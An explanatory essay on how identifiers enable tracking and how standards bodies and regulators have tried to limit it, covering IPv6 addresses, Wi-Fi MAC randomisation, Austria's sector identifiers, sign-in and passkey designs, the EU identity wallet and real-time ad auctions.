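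The Cures Act prohibits "information blocking", which means unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health records. The government began its first oversight of such cases in early 2026, according to HHS's *TEFCA, America's National Interoperability Network, Reaches Nearly 500 Million Health Records Exchanged*.

The argument that Epic's complaints are a pretext is a good reason not to let Epic decide which requests are genuine, but it does not show that the complaints are false. In 2024 a Carequality committee with no obvious reason to favour Epic ruled against two of Particle's customers, largely allowed the third to proceed and rejected the charge of disguise. Epic had accused GuardDog, and GuardDog itself made the admission.

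The penalties, though, favour disclosure. Information blocking can cost up to $1 million per violation, while Carequality cannot fine a firm that lies about why it wants records. A record company or network that refuses a request it doubts risks a fine, but if it answers, most of the risk falls on the patient.

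## Network addresses and privacy review at standards bodies, 1998 to 2026

Under the internet addressing rules of 1998, a laptop sent a permanent identifier to every website it visited, from every network it joined, whether or not the website requested one. A hospital, by contrast, sends a patient's record across the country only after somebody requests it.

The rules were part of IPv6, the version of the Internet Protocol that the IETF designed because its predecessor, IPv4, was running out of addresses. An IPv6 address has 128 bits. Routers use the first half, the prefix, to find the device's network, and the second half, the suffix, identifies the device on that network. The IETF wanted devices to choose their own addresses without a server, so each needed a suffix that no neighbour would choose. Every network card already had a suitable number, its Media Access Control (MAC) address,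 a 48-bit number that the manufacturer builds into the hardware. The IEEE, the engineering body behind the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards, assigns each manufacturer its own blocks of numbers so that no two cards have the same one.

### One suffix on every network

Suppose M. Lindqvist's laptop has the MAC address 00:1a:2b:3c:4d:5e. To extend this 48-bit address to 64 bits, the laptop splits it in the middle and inserts the fixed value ff:fe, which gives 00:1a:2b:ff:fe:3c:4d:5e. It then flips one bit of the first byte, a marker for globally unique numbers, so 00 becomes 02. In IPv6 notation, which drops leading zeros, the suffix is 21a:2bff:fe3c:4d5e. Each network she joins supplies the prefix.

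| Network | Address that a website sees |
|---|---|
| Home | 2001:db8:a1:1:21a:2bff:fe3c:4d5e |
| Office | 2001:db8:b2:7:21a:2bff:fe3c:4d5e |
| Hill Street Fertility Clinic, guest Wi-Fi | 2001:db8:c3:4:21a:2bff:fe3c:4d5e |

As Bortzmeyer (2021) explains in *RFC 8981*, a machine kept the same IPv6 address suffix when it changed networks, so others could follow it. A website that someone visited from several networks could match the visits on the suffix, even if she had deleted its cookies. The prefix often gives a rough location too, so a log of her visits was also a log of her movements. IPv4 had protected people from this more or less by accident, because a laptop usually received a new address on each network and the devices in a household often shared one.

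The old suffix also made devices easier to find. A 64-bit suffix has about 18 billion billion possible values, too many for an attacker to try. But in the old suffix, the manufacturer's block and the inserted ff:fe were predictable, which left 24 unknown bits, or 16.8 million values for each block.

### Temporary addresses

In January 2001 the IETF published an optional fix, RFC 3041. A device could generate a random address suffix for the connections it started, use it for new connections for a day and drop it after a week. It kept its permanent address for incoming connections, so that other machines could still reach it. The next version, RFC 4941 (2007), advised leaving temporary addresses off by default in case they disrupted applications. Microsoft turned them on in Windows anyway, which gave users more protection than the recommended default, whereas browser makers had ignored a protective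 default for cookies.

Devices that used temporary addresses still kept a permanent one. RFC 7217 (2014) gave the permanent address a new kind of suffix, which stays the same within a network but differs between networks. The device computes the suffix by hashing the network's prefix, details such as the Wi-Fi network's name, and a secret key stored on the device. Nobody can work backwards from the result to these inputs. Lindqvist's laptop would have the same suffix each time it returned to the clinic and a different one at the office, and nobody without the key could tell that both belonged to her. In 2017 RFC 8064 recommended this method as the default in place of suffixes built from hardware addresses.

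The current rules for temporary addresses are in RFC 8981, *Temporary Address Extensions for Stateless Address Autoconfiguration in IPv6* (Gont, Krishnan and colleagues, February 2021). Its stated aim is modest, to limit how long an eavesdropper can trivially link one device's activity. It cut the maximum life of an address from a week to two days and dropped the advice to leave the feature off. It also corrected a mistake in the earlier repair, which had let a device use one random suffix with several prefixes at once, so that the suffix linked the device's addresses. The revision took more than four years, according to Gont's mailing-list announcement, *RFC 8981 on Temporary Address Extensions for Stateless Address Autoconfiguration in IPv6* (2021).

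A temporary suffix hides which device in a household made a request, but the prefix still identifies the household's connection. If Lindqvist lives alone, she is the only household member who could have made the request. Some internet providers change a household's prefix from time to time, but an old printer that still builds its suffix from its MAC address keeps the same suffix, so any server it contacts before and after the change can link both prefixes to the same home.

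### Phones that send their addresses to everyone nearby

A MAC address normally stays within the local network, because routers replace that part of the message. But Wi-Fi sends it by radio and leaves it unencrypted so that each device can tell which messages to decrypt. A phone that is not connected to a network also broadcasts "probe requests" to find one, and these used to carry its permanent address. Anyone with a cheap receiver could therefore log the phones that passed. In 2013 The Independent reported that rubbish bins in London were logging phones this way.

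Starting with Apple's iOS 8 in September 2014, an iPhone looking for networks sent probe requests from random addresses and used its real address only when it connected.

At about the same time, in July 2014, the IEEE committee for Ethernet and Wi-Fi heard a tutorial on mass surveillance and, four days later, set up a privacy study group. Between November 2014 and March 2015, the IETF and the IEEE tested random addresses on the networks at their own meetings. *State of Affairs for Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* (Zúñiga, Bernardos and Andersdotter, 2025), published as RFC 9724, describes two findings from these trials.

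The chance of two devices on a network picking the same random address is negligible. Two of an address's 48 bits have fixed meanings, which leaves 46 to randomise, or about 70 trillion possible addresses. A network with 10,000 devices has about 50 million pairs of devices, so the chance that any pair matches is about one in 1.4 million.

The other finding was that devices send an identifier when they ask the network for an internet address, and an observer could track people by that instead.

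### The 2017 study

*A Study of MAC Address Randomization in Mobile Devices* (Martin, Mayberry and colleagues, 2017) reports the first large test of how well random addresses worked in public. The researchers, most of them at the US Naval Academy, recorded Wi-Fi traffic with cheap equipment for two years, until December 2016. They collected about 66 million probe requests containing 2.6 million different addresses, then tested individual phones in a shielded chamber.

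About 1.39 million of the addresses were random, and Apple devices had produced 1.33 million of those. One iPhone can produce thousands of addresses, so this does not mean that half of all devices were randomising. The vast majority of Android phones did not randomise, although Android had included the feature since 2015. The researchers never saw a phone from Samsung, the largest Android manufacturer, do it.

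Most Android phones that randomised their address still sent the real one in some probe requests while scanning, and whenever the user turned on the screen or received a call. Messages carry a sequence number that normally rises by one each time, so an observer could link the real address to the random ones.

| Time | Address in the probe request | Sequence number |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:01 | da:a1:19:4e:07:c2 (random) | 811 |
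| 09:00:02 | da:a1:19:b3:58:1f (random) | 812 |
| 09:00:03 | 00:1a:2b:77:10:9d (permanent) | 813 |

Some phones sent a Wi-Fi setup identifier that their makers had computed from the permanent address. The researchers calculated the identifiers for likely addresses in advance, stored them in a 2.5-terabyte table, and recovered the permanent address for 3,187 of 3,188 identifiers. They checked 1,417 of the recovered addresses against those the phones had sent openly, and all were correct. But only 29% of the random Android addresses came with this identifier, and iPhones never sent it. With all their methods combined, the researchers could defeat randomisation on about 96% of Android phones.

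They also found an attack that worked on every model they tried, including iPhones. Before sending data, a Wi-Fi device can send another a request to transmit, and the other replies that the channel is clear. The researchers sent this request to a phone's permanent address while the phone was scanning under random ones, and the phone replied. The attack works only if the attacker already knows the permanent address, which qualifies their claim that it can track every randomising device. In 2017 the address was not difficult to get. A colleague of Lindqvist's could have read hers from the office Wi-Fi and then used it to check whether she was near the clinic.

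### What phone makers changed

Several of the same researchers repeated the work under better conditions. In *Three Years Later*, Fenske, Brown and colleagues (2021) tested 160 phone models from 18 manufacturers in a shielded box, while a small robot tapped the screen to imitate a user. Nearly every phone with Android 10 or 11 randomised all 46 available bits of its address. Phones with Android 8 or later no longer sent the setup identifier, and many newer phones also randomised their sequence numbers. Recent Apple and Samsung phones no longer answered the request for permission to transmit, but some LG and Motorola models from 2019 still did.

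The 2017 study had recommended most of these changes, so it probably influenced them. But of the 51 phones that the researchers could update to a newer system, 13 became better at randomising addresses, 37 behaved as before, and one got worse. In recordings from public places, the share of probe requests sent from a hardware address fell from 81.6% in 2016 to 56.0% in 2019–2020. Fenske and colleagues warn that neither set of recordings is representative.

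They saw no clear improvement in the list of supported technical features that a probe request also carries. The combination of features often reveals a phone's model or product generation. Google had cut its phones' list to three items for privacy. Hardly any other phones sent exactly those three, so the short list marked a phone as one of Google's, and there were few other Google phones for it to blend in with. A privacy measure that only one company uses can make its customers stand out, which is a good reason for a common standard.

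Phones next began using random addresses after connecting to a network. Android 10 made this the default for new networks in 2019, and iOS 14 followed in 2020. The phone creates a separate address for each network and reuses it on every visit, so Lindqvist's phone would show one address at work and another at the clinic. But the phone typically recognises a network by its name, so an attacker who sets up a hotspot named after a café chain's Wi-Fi can see the same address that the phone uses in the cafés. Replacing addresses regularly would limit this. A test version of iOS 14 replaced them after 48 hours, but Apple dropped the feature before release.

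### The cost to networks

Apple had a practical reason for dropping it. Henry and Lee (2025) explain in *Randomized and Changing Media Access Control (MAC) Addresses* that network engineers had long assumed a machine would keep one address. Switches record which cable leads to each address, and access points pass a phone's details to one another by address as its owner walks through a building. If the address changes, a session can break and data in transit can be lost. Some operators also use the address to decide who may connect, to share capacity among customers, or to identify a suspect's traffic when the law requires it.

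Suppose a café's network has 250 internet addresses and assigns each one for a day. If 40 phones stay connected and each changes its MAC address every hour, the network treats them as 40 new devices an hour and runs out of addresses in a little over six hours. The owner sees only that the Wi-Fi has stopped working.

Henry and Lee accept that privacy matters more than continuity on some networks and less on others. A home or office has more need to recognise its devices than an airport does. Using a different address for each network is a reasonable compromise because most services that rely on a stable address keep working, but two networks can't match their logs by address. In 2020 the IEEE started two projects, one to restore services that random addresses had disrupted and another to improve privacy further. Both were still running in 2024.

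Zúñiga and colleagues tested the main operating systems in September 2021 and had detected no significant changes by March 2025. Android and iOS used random MAC addresses by default for scanning and for new networks. But the researchers cite reports that some phones' own software sent the MAC address and other details back over the internet about every 20 minutes, which would defeat the purpose of randomization.

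### A questionnaire for protocol designers

While phone makers were changing addresses, standards bodies were trying to catch such problems earlier. The Internet Architecture Board's guide, RFC 6973 (2013), lists nine threats for designers to consider. Surveillance, theft of stored data, intrusion and misattribution (blaming one person for what another did) overlap with ordinary security, while the other five are more specific to privacy.

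- Correlation is the guide's name for what Solove calls aggregation.
- Identification links information to a particular person.
- Secondary use covers, for example, a login server whose operator uses its records to track where people are.
- Disclosure reveals something that changes how others judge a person.
- Exclusion keeps people from knowing what others hold about them or having any say in it.

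Cooper and colleagues add that preventing secondary use is typically outside the scope of IETF protocols. That is realistic, since a message format cannot control what the recipient does with the data. But it leaves others to prevent secondary use, which was behind most of the harm in the history of the Social Security number.

The guide ends with a questionnaire. Some of its questions, applied to the two kinds of IPv6 suffix, show what it can catch.

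| Question | Hardware suffix, 1998 | Temporary suffix, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Can others use the identifier to link separate interactions? | Yes, on any network, for the life of the hardware | Yes, but for two days at most |
| How often does the specification recommend replacing it? | Never | Daily |
| Does the default expose as little as possible? If not, why not? | No, because a unique number was already available | Largely, on devices that turn it on |

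The last question is probably the most useful because designers have to justify a default in writing to answer it. But the guide is informational and recommends no particular practices, and a working group can publish a protocol without answering any of the questions. The questions apply equally well to the current drafts on how AI agents find one another.

The IETF took a firmer position after Edward Snowden disclosed mass surveillance in 2013. RFC 7258, published in May 2014 as one of the IETF's "best current practices", states that pervasive monitoring is an attack and that designers should mitigate it where possible. A working group must be able to explain, if asked, how it considered pervasive monitoring, but it need not write a separate section on the subject or adopt any particular defence.

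### Whether review changes designs

RFC 8981 cites the IETF's policy as a reason it no longer advises devices to keep temporary IPv6 addresses off. A similar change followed in TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The 2013 guide had warned about reused session numbers, and the 2018 version of TLS advises browsers not to use the same session ticket twice.

The evidence from Wi-Fi is weaker. Apple introduced random addresses two months before the joint trials began and four years before the IEEE wrote them into the Wi-Fi standard in 2018. The standard drew on research into how randomisation fails, and the study group's work led to a 2020 recommendation that new identifiers be temporary unless there is a compelling reason to make them permanent. Review therefore refined a design that a company had already adopted. Apple also had little to lose by adopting it, since it was not selling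 the tracking data and the inconvenience fell mostly on people who ran networks, whereas the browser makers that ignored the cookie rule had customers who wanted the tracking.

These cases probably understate what review achieves, because a field that a working group deletes from an early draft leaves little trace. They also leave out protocols whose designers filled in the questionnaire and changed nothing. Both the deleted fields and the unchanged protocols are hard to count.

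The W3C's review of the Battery Status API missed a privacy problem. The API let a web page read a device's charge level and estimated remaining battery time, so the page could do less work when power was low. The 2012 specification described the effect on privacy as minimal and did not require browsers to ask the user's permission. Firefox and Chrome both adopted the API.

In 2015 Lukasz Olejnik and three other researchers showed that a battery's charge level and remaining seconds had about 14 million possible combinations. If a script on the newspaper's site and another on the clinic's site read the same pair within half a minute, they were almost certainly on the same device. An advertising company could use this to recognise Lindqvist just after she had deleted her cookies. On Linux, Firefox also reported the charge so precisely that a script could estimate the battery's capacity, which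 changes slowly and would therefore identify a device for longer. A 2016 Princeton survey of a million websites found two tracking scripts that read the battery.

Outside researchers found that websites could use the Battery Status API to help track users, three years after the W3C working group had considered privacy and dismissed the risk. Mozilla first made Firefox round the battery readings and then, in 2017, removed websites' access to them. Chrome kept the feature, and the W3C kept the specification but tightened it.

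The W3C developed its self-review questionnaire on security and privacy over the same period, and some of its questions might have caught this. The questions cover what a feature exposes to websites, whether that is the minimum needed, and how the feature behaves inside third-party content. To save power, for example, a page needs only a signal that the battery is low. W3C rules require a group to seek wide review before its specification advances, and reviewers can object, but the group fills in the questionnaire about its own work. Browser makers then decide which features to ship, and the W3C cannot make them remove one.

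## A different identifier for each service, 2004 to 2026

A pairwise identifier differs for each service, so two services cannot use it to match their records. A phone uses one when it shows each Wi-Fi network a different address. *The Austrian E-Government Act* (2004) based the country's electronic government on the same idea, giving each branch of administration its own number for the same person, whereas American agencies share the Social Security number.

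### Austria's numbers for each sector

Every resident of Austria has a 12-digit number in a central register. Offices may not identify people by it in electronic procedures, because a single number would let them follow a person from one service to the next, as the technical guide to ID Austria, the national login system, explains. Instead, a central authority turns the register number into a separate identifier for each sector, in two steps:

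- source number = Encrypt(secret key, register number)
- sector identifier = Hash(source number + sector code)

A hash is a one-way calculation, of the same kind that devices use for their IPv6 suffixes, that turns any input into a string of fixed length. *Austrian E-Government Infrastructure* (Theuermann, 2019) gives the example of register number 000247681888, which is encrypted to produce the source number Qq03dPrgcHsx3G0lKSH6SQ==. The authority then adds a fixed prefix and the code BW, for building and housing, and hashes the result to get j/NxdRQhp+tNyE9WhHdBSYuy3hA=. The input would end in GH for health or SA for tax, and each would produce an unrelated string.

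In a version of that hash simple enough to calculate by hand, the source number is 4127, the code for tax is 11 and the code for health is 12.

| Step | Tax | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Add the sector code | 412711 | 412712 |
| Square the result | 170330369521 | 170331194944 |
| Keep digits 7 to 10 | 3695 | 1949 |

The tax office files this person under 3695 and the health office under 1949, and neither number can be read directly from the other. But this toy example is easy to break because it has only 10,000 possible source numbers. A clerk could try them all, keep the few that give 3695 for tax, and work out the health number for each. The real source number has 128 bits, which allows far too many values to try.

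The first step, encryption, matters for the same reason. A 12-digit register number has at most a trillion possible values, and a modern graphics card can hash them all in minutes. If the authority hashed the register number directly, without first encrypting it with the secret key, any office could trace everyone's identifiers in every sector back to their register numbers.

Anyone who holds a source number can calculate every identifier derived from it, so the act forbids offices to store it. The authority recalculates it when needed and then discards it. Offices may not print a sector identifier in letters, even to the person it identifies. Companies can also use the system, with their own registration number in place of the sector code, so a bank and an insurer receive different identifiers for the same customer. Anyone who unlawfully obtains a source number or an identifier to gather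 data about a person can be fined up to €20,000, according to JUSLINE's *§ 22 E-GovG Unzulässige Verarbeitung von Stammzahlen oder bPK*.

### How Austrian offices still match records

The act still allows offices to cooperate. Suppose the tax office has to send someone's income details to a health office. It asks the authority for her health identifier, and the authority encrypts this so that only the health office can read it. The authority also mixes in extra data so that the tax office can't learn anything about her from the encrypted string. The tax office sends the string with the income details, and the health office decrypts it to find her record. The two offices can therefore join their data without the tax office seeing her health identifier.

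Under the current law, as JUSLINE reproduces it, the authority can do this without the person's involvement in some cases, including when one office assists another. Offices that regularly send data to another sector apply for encrypted identifiers on a standard form, Stammzahlenregisterbehörde's *Ausstattung mit verschlüsselten bereichsspezifischen Personenkennzeichen (vbPK)* (2024), with one form for each receiving office and sector. A single login to the government portal, oesterreich.gv.at, passes on the user's name, birth date and identifier for the portal's own sector, plus twelve encrypted identifiers for other sectors, including health and tax.

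Researchers can also match records. BMF's *SZR-Anwendungsdokumentation* (2023), a finance ministry guide, describes how an approved research organisation uploads a file of up to 100,000 people, with each person's name and at least one other detail, such as a birth date. Usually within a day, it gets back a research identifier for each person the authority could find. It also receives an encrypted identifier that only the national statistics office can read. All research counts as one sector, so a person's research identifier is the same in every project and at every institute, and researchers can link two studies of the same people. The guide says organisations should not pass the research identifier to others as a common key, but only the rules stop two institutes from comparing files.

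*bPk#* (Krenn, Lesaignoux and Ramacher, 2026) reports that the central authority handles more than 2.5 billion queries a year. That is roughly 270 per resident. The figure includes ordinary logins and queries involving private companies, so it does not measure how often offices match records across sectors.

Krenn and colleagues point out that the central authority learns who logs in to which service, when and how often, and that an intruder who could read this data could build detailed profiles of millions of people. An outage would also leave offices without identifiers. In their alternative, people's own devices calculate the identifiers and attach a mathematical proof that the calculation is correct, which takes less than 5 milliseconds to produce. The authority would step in only when unavoidable, such as to link sectors or unmask someone. German identity cards already calculate a separate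 pseudonym for each service, but without such a proof.

Austria has made it hard for offices to join records on their own. But lawful matching requires an authority that can link sectors, and that authority can join almost all the records.

### Signing in through another company

Much of the web works in a similar way when people sign in to one site with an account from another. The usual standard is OpenID Connect, from the OpenID Foundation. The company that holds the account, the provider, checks the password and sends the site a message that identifies the user by a value called the subject. A provider can send every site the same value, which would be a join key, or it can send pairwise ones. Dzhuvinov, in *Core 8.1*, a proposal to revise the standard, quotes its example formula:

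subject = SHA-256(sector identifier ‖ account ID ‖ salt)

SHA-256 is a newer hash than the SHA-1 that Austria uses. The bars mean that the provider joins the three values end to end. The sector identifier is usually the site's domain name. The salt is a secret added by the provider that does the same job as Austria's encryption key. Without it, a site that knew someone's account ID could calculate the subject that any other site holds for that person. Dzhuvinov had seen developers copy the example exactly, and wanted the standard to recommend an established method for hashing with a secret key instead.

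Pairwise identifiers are optional. Ory's *OpenID Connect*, the manual for one sign-in server, lists the shared identifier as the default. It also warns operators never to change the salt once the system is running, because that would change every user's identifier. Pairwise identifiers can also fail unnoticed. Curity's *Pairwise Subject Identifiers* describes a company that registers many applications from one template. If the applications all inherit the same sector identifier, they all receive the same identifier for a given user, so Curity's server uses each application's ID instead.

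It is unclear how many providers issue pairwise identifiers, but researchers could count how many support them, because each provider lists its supported types in a public configuration file. Proposals for AI agent identifiers face the same choice of default. A draft from the OpenID Foundation (2026) goes further, with identifiers that change at every login, so that even a single site cannot use them to link two visits.

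Whichever type a provider uses, the provider itself sees every site where its users sign in.

### A separate key for each website

FIDO, an industry alliance, and the W3C developed a way to sign in without a provider in the middle, commonly known as passkeys. When someone registers with a website, her phone or security key creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one and gives the site the public one. At each login the site sends a random number, the device signs it with the private key, and the site checks the signature with the public key. The browser lets only that site's pages use the key pair. If two sites compared their user databases, they would find unrelated public keys. According to W3C (2025), a site cannot even detect that keys made for other sites exist.

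A FIDO feature called attestation could undo this. Some site operators, such as banks, want to know that a key is stored in secure hardware, so a device can also sign the new key with a second key that its manufacturer installed. If every device had its own attestation key, two sites that requested attestation would receive the same certificate from the same device, and that certificate would be as good a join key as a cookie number.

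FIDO responded by requiring at least 100,000 devices to share the same attestation key, as Ackermann (2019) explained in a discussion of the W3C standard. A site's operator can therefore infer from the key only that the visitor owns one of those devices. Their owners form the visitor's anonymity set.

That minimum applies to the whole batch, and the number of those devices used at any one site can be much smaller. Suppose one person in a thousand owns a device from a given batch. About two of the 2,000 patients who log in to the Hill Street Fertility Clinic would have one. If the shoe shop receives the same attestation key, and the owners' devices are otherwise alike, the match multiplies the odds that the two accounts belong to the same person by about 1,000. The postcode in the earlier record linkage example multiplied them by 1,600.

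Larger batches would hide people better, but a stolen key would affect more devices. Ackermann imagines a manufacturer with ten million devices and a single key. If someone extracts the key, the manufacturer has to revoke all ten million. With batches of 100,000, it would have to revoke only one device in a hundred. Lindemann (2019) therefore also wanted an upper limit, perhaps in the millions. Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, notes that some small manufacturers may never sell enough devices to fill a batch, and that the rule has not always held in practice.

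Android has been moving away from batches. A Google server issues each app that uses attestation its own certificate, which lasts about 30 days. Willden (2023) reported that about 100 million devices were already using the new system. In February 2026 a contributor's *Proposal* asked the W3C group to forbid any attestation that could link a device across sites without the user's permission.

### The email address at both sites

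Suppose M. Lindqvist registers with the clinic and the shoe shop, and both use everything described so far. Their files might look like this.

| Field | Clinic | Shoe shop |
|---|---|---|
| Subject from the sign-in provider | 7f3a91… | c2104e… |
| Passkey's public key | 04b8d2… | 04e61c… |
| Email address | m.lindqvist@example.org | m.lindqvist@example.org |
| Mobile number | the same at both | the same at both |
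| Payment card | the same at both | the same at both |

Anyone with both files can ignore the first two rows. Many sites ask for an email address when someone opens an account, often to send receipts or reset passwords. Apple's sign-in service extends the pairwise principle to email by offering a substitute address for each site that forwards to the real one, but few people have a second phone number or a new card for every shop.

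Austria has the same weakness. A bank and an insurer that collude cannot link customers directly by a shared identifier, an example given in an interview by Ciobanu for the trade site The Paypers. But both know their customers' names and birth dates, and Fellegi and Sunter's method needs little more to match the records. The hash cannot prevent that kind of matching, so the law has to deter it.

Pairwise identifiers still help. Someone who steals one database cannot use its identifiers to find the same people in another. Sites that collect nothing else, such as a newspaper that uses the identifier only to remember a reader's settings, cannot match their records of her at all.

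### The European wallet

The European Union has tried to write the principle into law. An amended regulation requires member states to offer citizens a digital identity wallet, a phone app for official credentials such as an identity card or driving licence, by the end of 2026. The wallet's technical framework must prevent credential issuers from obtaining data that would let them track or link how people use their credentials. It must also support techniques that ensure unlinkability where a service does not need to identify the person. The published text misprinted "unlinkability" as "unlikeability" until a correction in April 2025 (Flamini, Lehmann and Zacharakis, 2026, *Anonymous Credentials for the EUDI Wallet*).

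The EU's technical design lets a person reveal one fact at a time. A government puts a scrambled version of each fact (name, birth date, address, whether the holder is over 18) into the credential and signs the whole set. When Lindqvist proves her age, her wallet sends the signed credential and unscrambles only the entry for "over 18". A wine shop and a website with adult content would not learn her name, but both would receive the same signature.

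| What the wallet sends | Wine shop | Adult website |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed fact | Over 18 | Over 18 |
| Government's signature | 9c41e7… | 9c41e7… |
| Wallet's public key | 04a81d… | 04a81d… |

The signature and the public key are both join keys. If the wine shop also has her delivery address, it can link her name to the other visit. In 2024 a group of cryptographers raised this problem with the wallet's designers, and one of the cryptographers, Anja Lehmann, still says the design fails the regulation's unlinkability requirement.

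One reply is batch issuance. The government gives each wallet many credentials with the same facts but different keys, scrambling and signatures, and the wallet uses each one once. Two shops then cannot match their records by signature. Lehmann calls this expensive and cumbersome. If 100 million people each showed a credential five times a week, governments would have to sign 26 billion a year. A wallet that ran out would have to fetch more or reuse an old credential, and reuse would make the wallet linkable again.

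Batch issuance also doesn't prevent tracking by the government, which has seen every signature it issued. If the government kept a list of those signatures and obtained the shops' logs, it could match the two and learn where each person had been. Lehmann considers this impossible to fix with ordinary signatures, because the issuer has to produce the same value that the shop later sees.

The other solution is for the wallet to send a zero-knowledge proof instead of the signature. The shop can then verify that the wallet holds a valid government signature on a credential for someone over 18, but learns nothing else. The wallet makes a new proof each time, and nobody can link two proofs, even with the government's help. Cryptographers call credentials that work this way anonymous credentials. A user who wants a site to recognise her on her next visit can still have a pseudonym that works only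 there, as *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials* (2025) describes.

The designers chose ordinary signatures because the secure chips in phones already produce them and governments have long experience of certifying them. In July 2024, the cryptographers' *Follow-up to Cryptographers’ Feedback on the EUDI ARF* (2024) answered the hardware objection by explaining how to make anonymous credentials work with those chips. But the EU data protection supervisor's *TechDispatch #3/2025* (2025) observed that anonymous credentials are not new and have still not been widely adopted. *SoK* (Bormann and Lehmann, 2026) reported that wallet proposals still relied on ordinary signatures while work on standards for anonymous credentials continued.

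The default had not changed by September 2026, when Moro (2026) found that the EU framework still used formats that fall short of true unlinkability and showed little sign of adopting anonymous credentials. The first wallets will therefore probably rely on one-time credentials at best. Their users will have to trust governments not to compare the signatures they issued with the ones shops received.

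## Advertising auctions and phone identifiers, 2010 to 2026

A smartphone gives all its apps the same advertising identifier, unlike Austria's system, which uses a separate number for each sector. Apple introduced its version in 2012 and Google in 2013. The identifier was an improvement at the time because users could at least reset it, unlike the permanent hardware numbers that apps had been reading. It is a string of 32 letters and digits that doesn't include a name, and advertisers use it to recognise a phone in auctions for ad space in free apps.

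### One auction, step by step

Six advertising companies, three that buy ad space and three that sell it, started OpenRTB in November 2010. They first wanted a common format for block lists, the lists of advertisers a publisher refuses. The mobile advertising firm Nexage then proposed a format for the auctions themselves. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, adopted OpenRTB as a standard in January 2012, and its technical arm, IAB Tech Lab, publishes it. The *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) states the project's mission as helping auction markets grow by giving buyers and sellers a common language.

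Suppose M. Lindqvist opens a weather app in the waiting room of the Hill Street Fertility Clinic.

1. Code inside the app asks an exchange, the company that runs the auction, for an advertisement.
2. The exchange writes a bid request describing the space, the app, the phone and its user, and sends it to many bidders at once.
3. Each bidder looks up the identifier in its own files, decides what this viewer is worth to its clients, and replies with a price. One sample request in the standard allows 120 milliseconds.
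4. The exchange picks a winner and passes its advertisement to the phone. It may also tell the losers why they lost.

A shortened bid request, with invented values, looks like this.

```
{
  "id": "b7Kq20",
  "imp": [ { "id": "1", "banner": { "w": 320, "h": 50 } } ],
  "app": { "name": "Pocket Weather" },
  "device": {
    "ifa": "3f9c1a52-77d0-4e1b-9a46-c05be2d81f37",
    "lmt": 0,
    "ip": "203.0.113.24",
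    "geo": { "lat": 52.12345, "lon": 4.12345, "accuracy": 12 }
  },
  "user": { "yob": 1987, "gender": "F" }
}
```

In the bid request, "ifa" holds the advertising identifier, "geo" gives the phone's location to within 12 metres, and "lmt" is 0 because the user has not asked to limit tracking. A request from a website contains the page's address instead of the app's name. The ICO (2019), Britain's data protection regulator, noted that bidders could learn which health condition someone had been searching for.

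A request must contain only its own number and a description of at least one advertising space. The standard calls a field required if leaving it out would break the protocol, and an auction can run without identifying the viewer. But sellers have a reason to fill in the other fields. Suppose one viewer in a thousand has just left a pair of boots in a shoe shop's online basket. An advertisement is worth 5 cents to the shop if that person sees it, and a twentieth of a cent if anyone else does. A bidder that recognises the phone can offer 5 cents for that viewer, while a bidder that cannot must offer the average, about 0.055 cents, every time. Because different shops want different people, a seller usually earns more when bidders can tell whose phone it is. According to staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, buyers have pushed publishers to share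 as much data as possible, particularly location. Some exchanges also require more than the standard does. The MediaGrid's *Device Object* lists the phone's identifier as compulsory for requests from apps.

Losing bidders receive all this because a bidder has to read the request before it can bid. The exchange cannot take the data back afterwards, and the FTC staff cite experts who see few if any technical controls to stop losing bidders from keeping it. The standard's privacy section is one short paragraph that points to a "do not track" flag, a flag for children's privacy law and a field for user preferences. These work only if the recipient honors them.

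### Estimates of the volume

The best-known estimate comes from an opponent of the system, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), whose *RTB online ad auctions* describes its lawsuits against the industry in several countries. ICCL's *The Biggest Data Breach* (2022) estimates that the system broadcasts data about people in the United States and Europe 178 trillion times a year, and reports that Google alone allowed 4,698 companies to receive such data about Americans. Foundations that support digital rights work helped fund the estimate. The underlying counts are industry figures from a confidential source, so outsiders cannot check them. ICCL considers them low because they leave out Facebook and Amazon.

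ICCL's most widely repeated figure is 747 broadcasts a day for the average American, which Lina Khan cited when she was chair of the FTC. It is a poor average because it is the plain mean of ICCL's figures for the 50 states and the District of Columbia, so Wyoming counts as much as California. Dividing ICCL's daily American total of 294 billion by a population of about 332 million gives nearly 890. Both figures measure how often data is sent out, not how many advertisements people see.

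### From bid requests to location histories

A company that keeps the requests it receives soon has a table like this one.

| Identifier | App | Place | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3f9c1a52… | Puzzle game | House in Mill Lane | Monday, 23:40 |
| 3f9c1a52… | Pocket Weather | Hill Street Fertility Clinic | Tuesday, 09:02 |
| 3f9c1a52… | Puzzle game | Office park | Tuesday, 10:15 |
| 3f9c1a52… | Running tracker | House in Mill Lane | Tuesday, 19:30 |

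The three app makers' data can be joined even if they have never heard of one another, because OpenRTB puts it in the same fields and the identifier serves as the join key. The table contains no names, but it shows where the phone spends its nights and its days, and few people share both addresses. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, describes how a commercial tool called Locate X builds such location histories over months or years, from app data as well as auctions.

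The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024) alleges that Mobilewalla, a data broker in Georgia, bid for advertising space on behalf of clients and kept the identifier, time and precise location from the requests, even when it lost the auction. It also alleges that the exchanges' rules forbade using the data for anything other than advertising. About 60% of Mobilewalla's location data came from auctions between 2018 and June 2020, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *FTC targets Mobilewalla over use of real-time bidding location data*.

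Mobilewalla sold the raw coordinates with their identifiers. It sorted phones into groups by where they had been, and sold lists of pregnant women, Hispanic churchgoers and people who had attended political protests. It also bought phone numbers, which can lead to a name when paired with an advertising identifier. The company relied on its suppliers to obtain people's consent. To check a new supplier, it typically used a questionnaire and read the notices in three to five apps, although some suppliers collected data from thousands of apps.

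The FTC made the settlement final on 13 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission issued finalised order against Mobilewalla over collection and sale*. Mobilewalla may no longer collect or keep auction data for any purpose except taking part in the auctions. It may not sell data about visits to sensitive sites such as clinics, places of worship and shelters, and it must delete old location data unless it can show consent or make the data harmless. The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine. The case was the first in which the FTC treated keeping auction data as an unfair practice. A lawyer for advertising companies said in MediaPost's *FTC Restricts Mobilewalla From Collecting RTB Location Data* that the ban might also cover data from winning bids.

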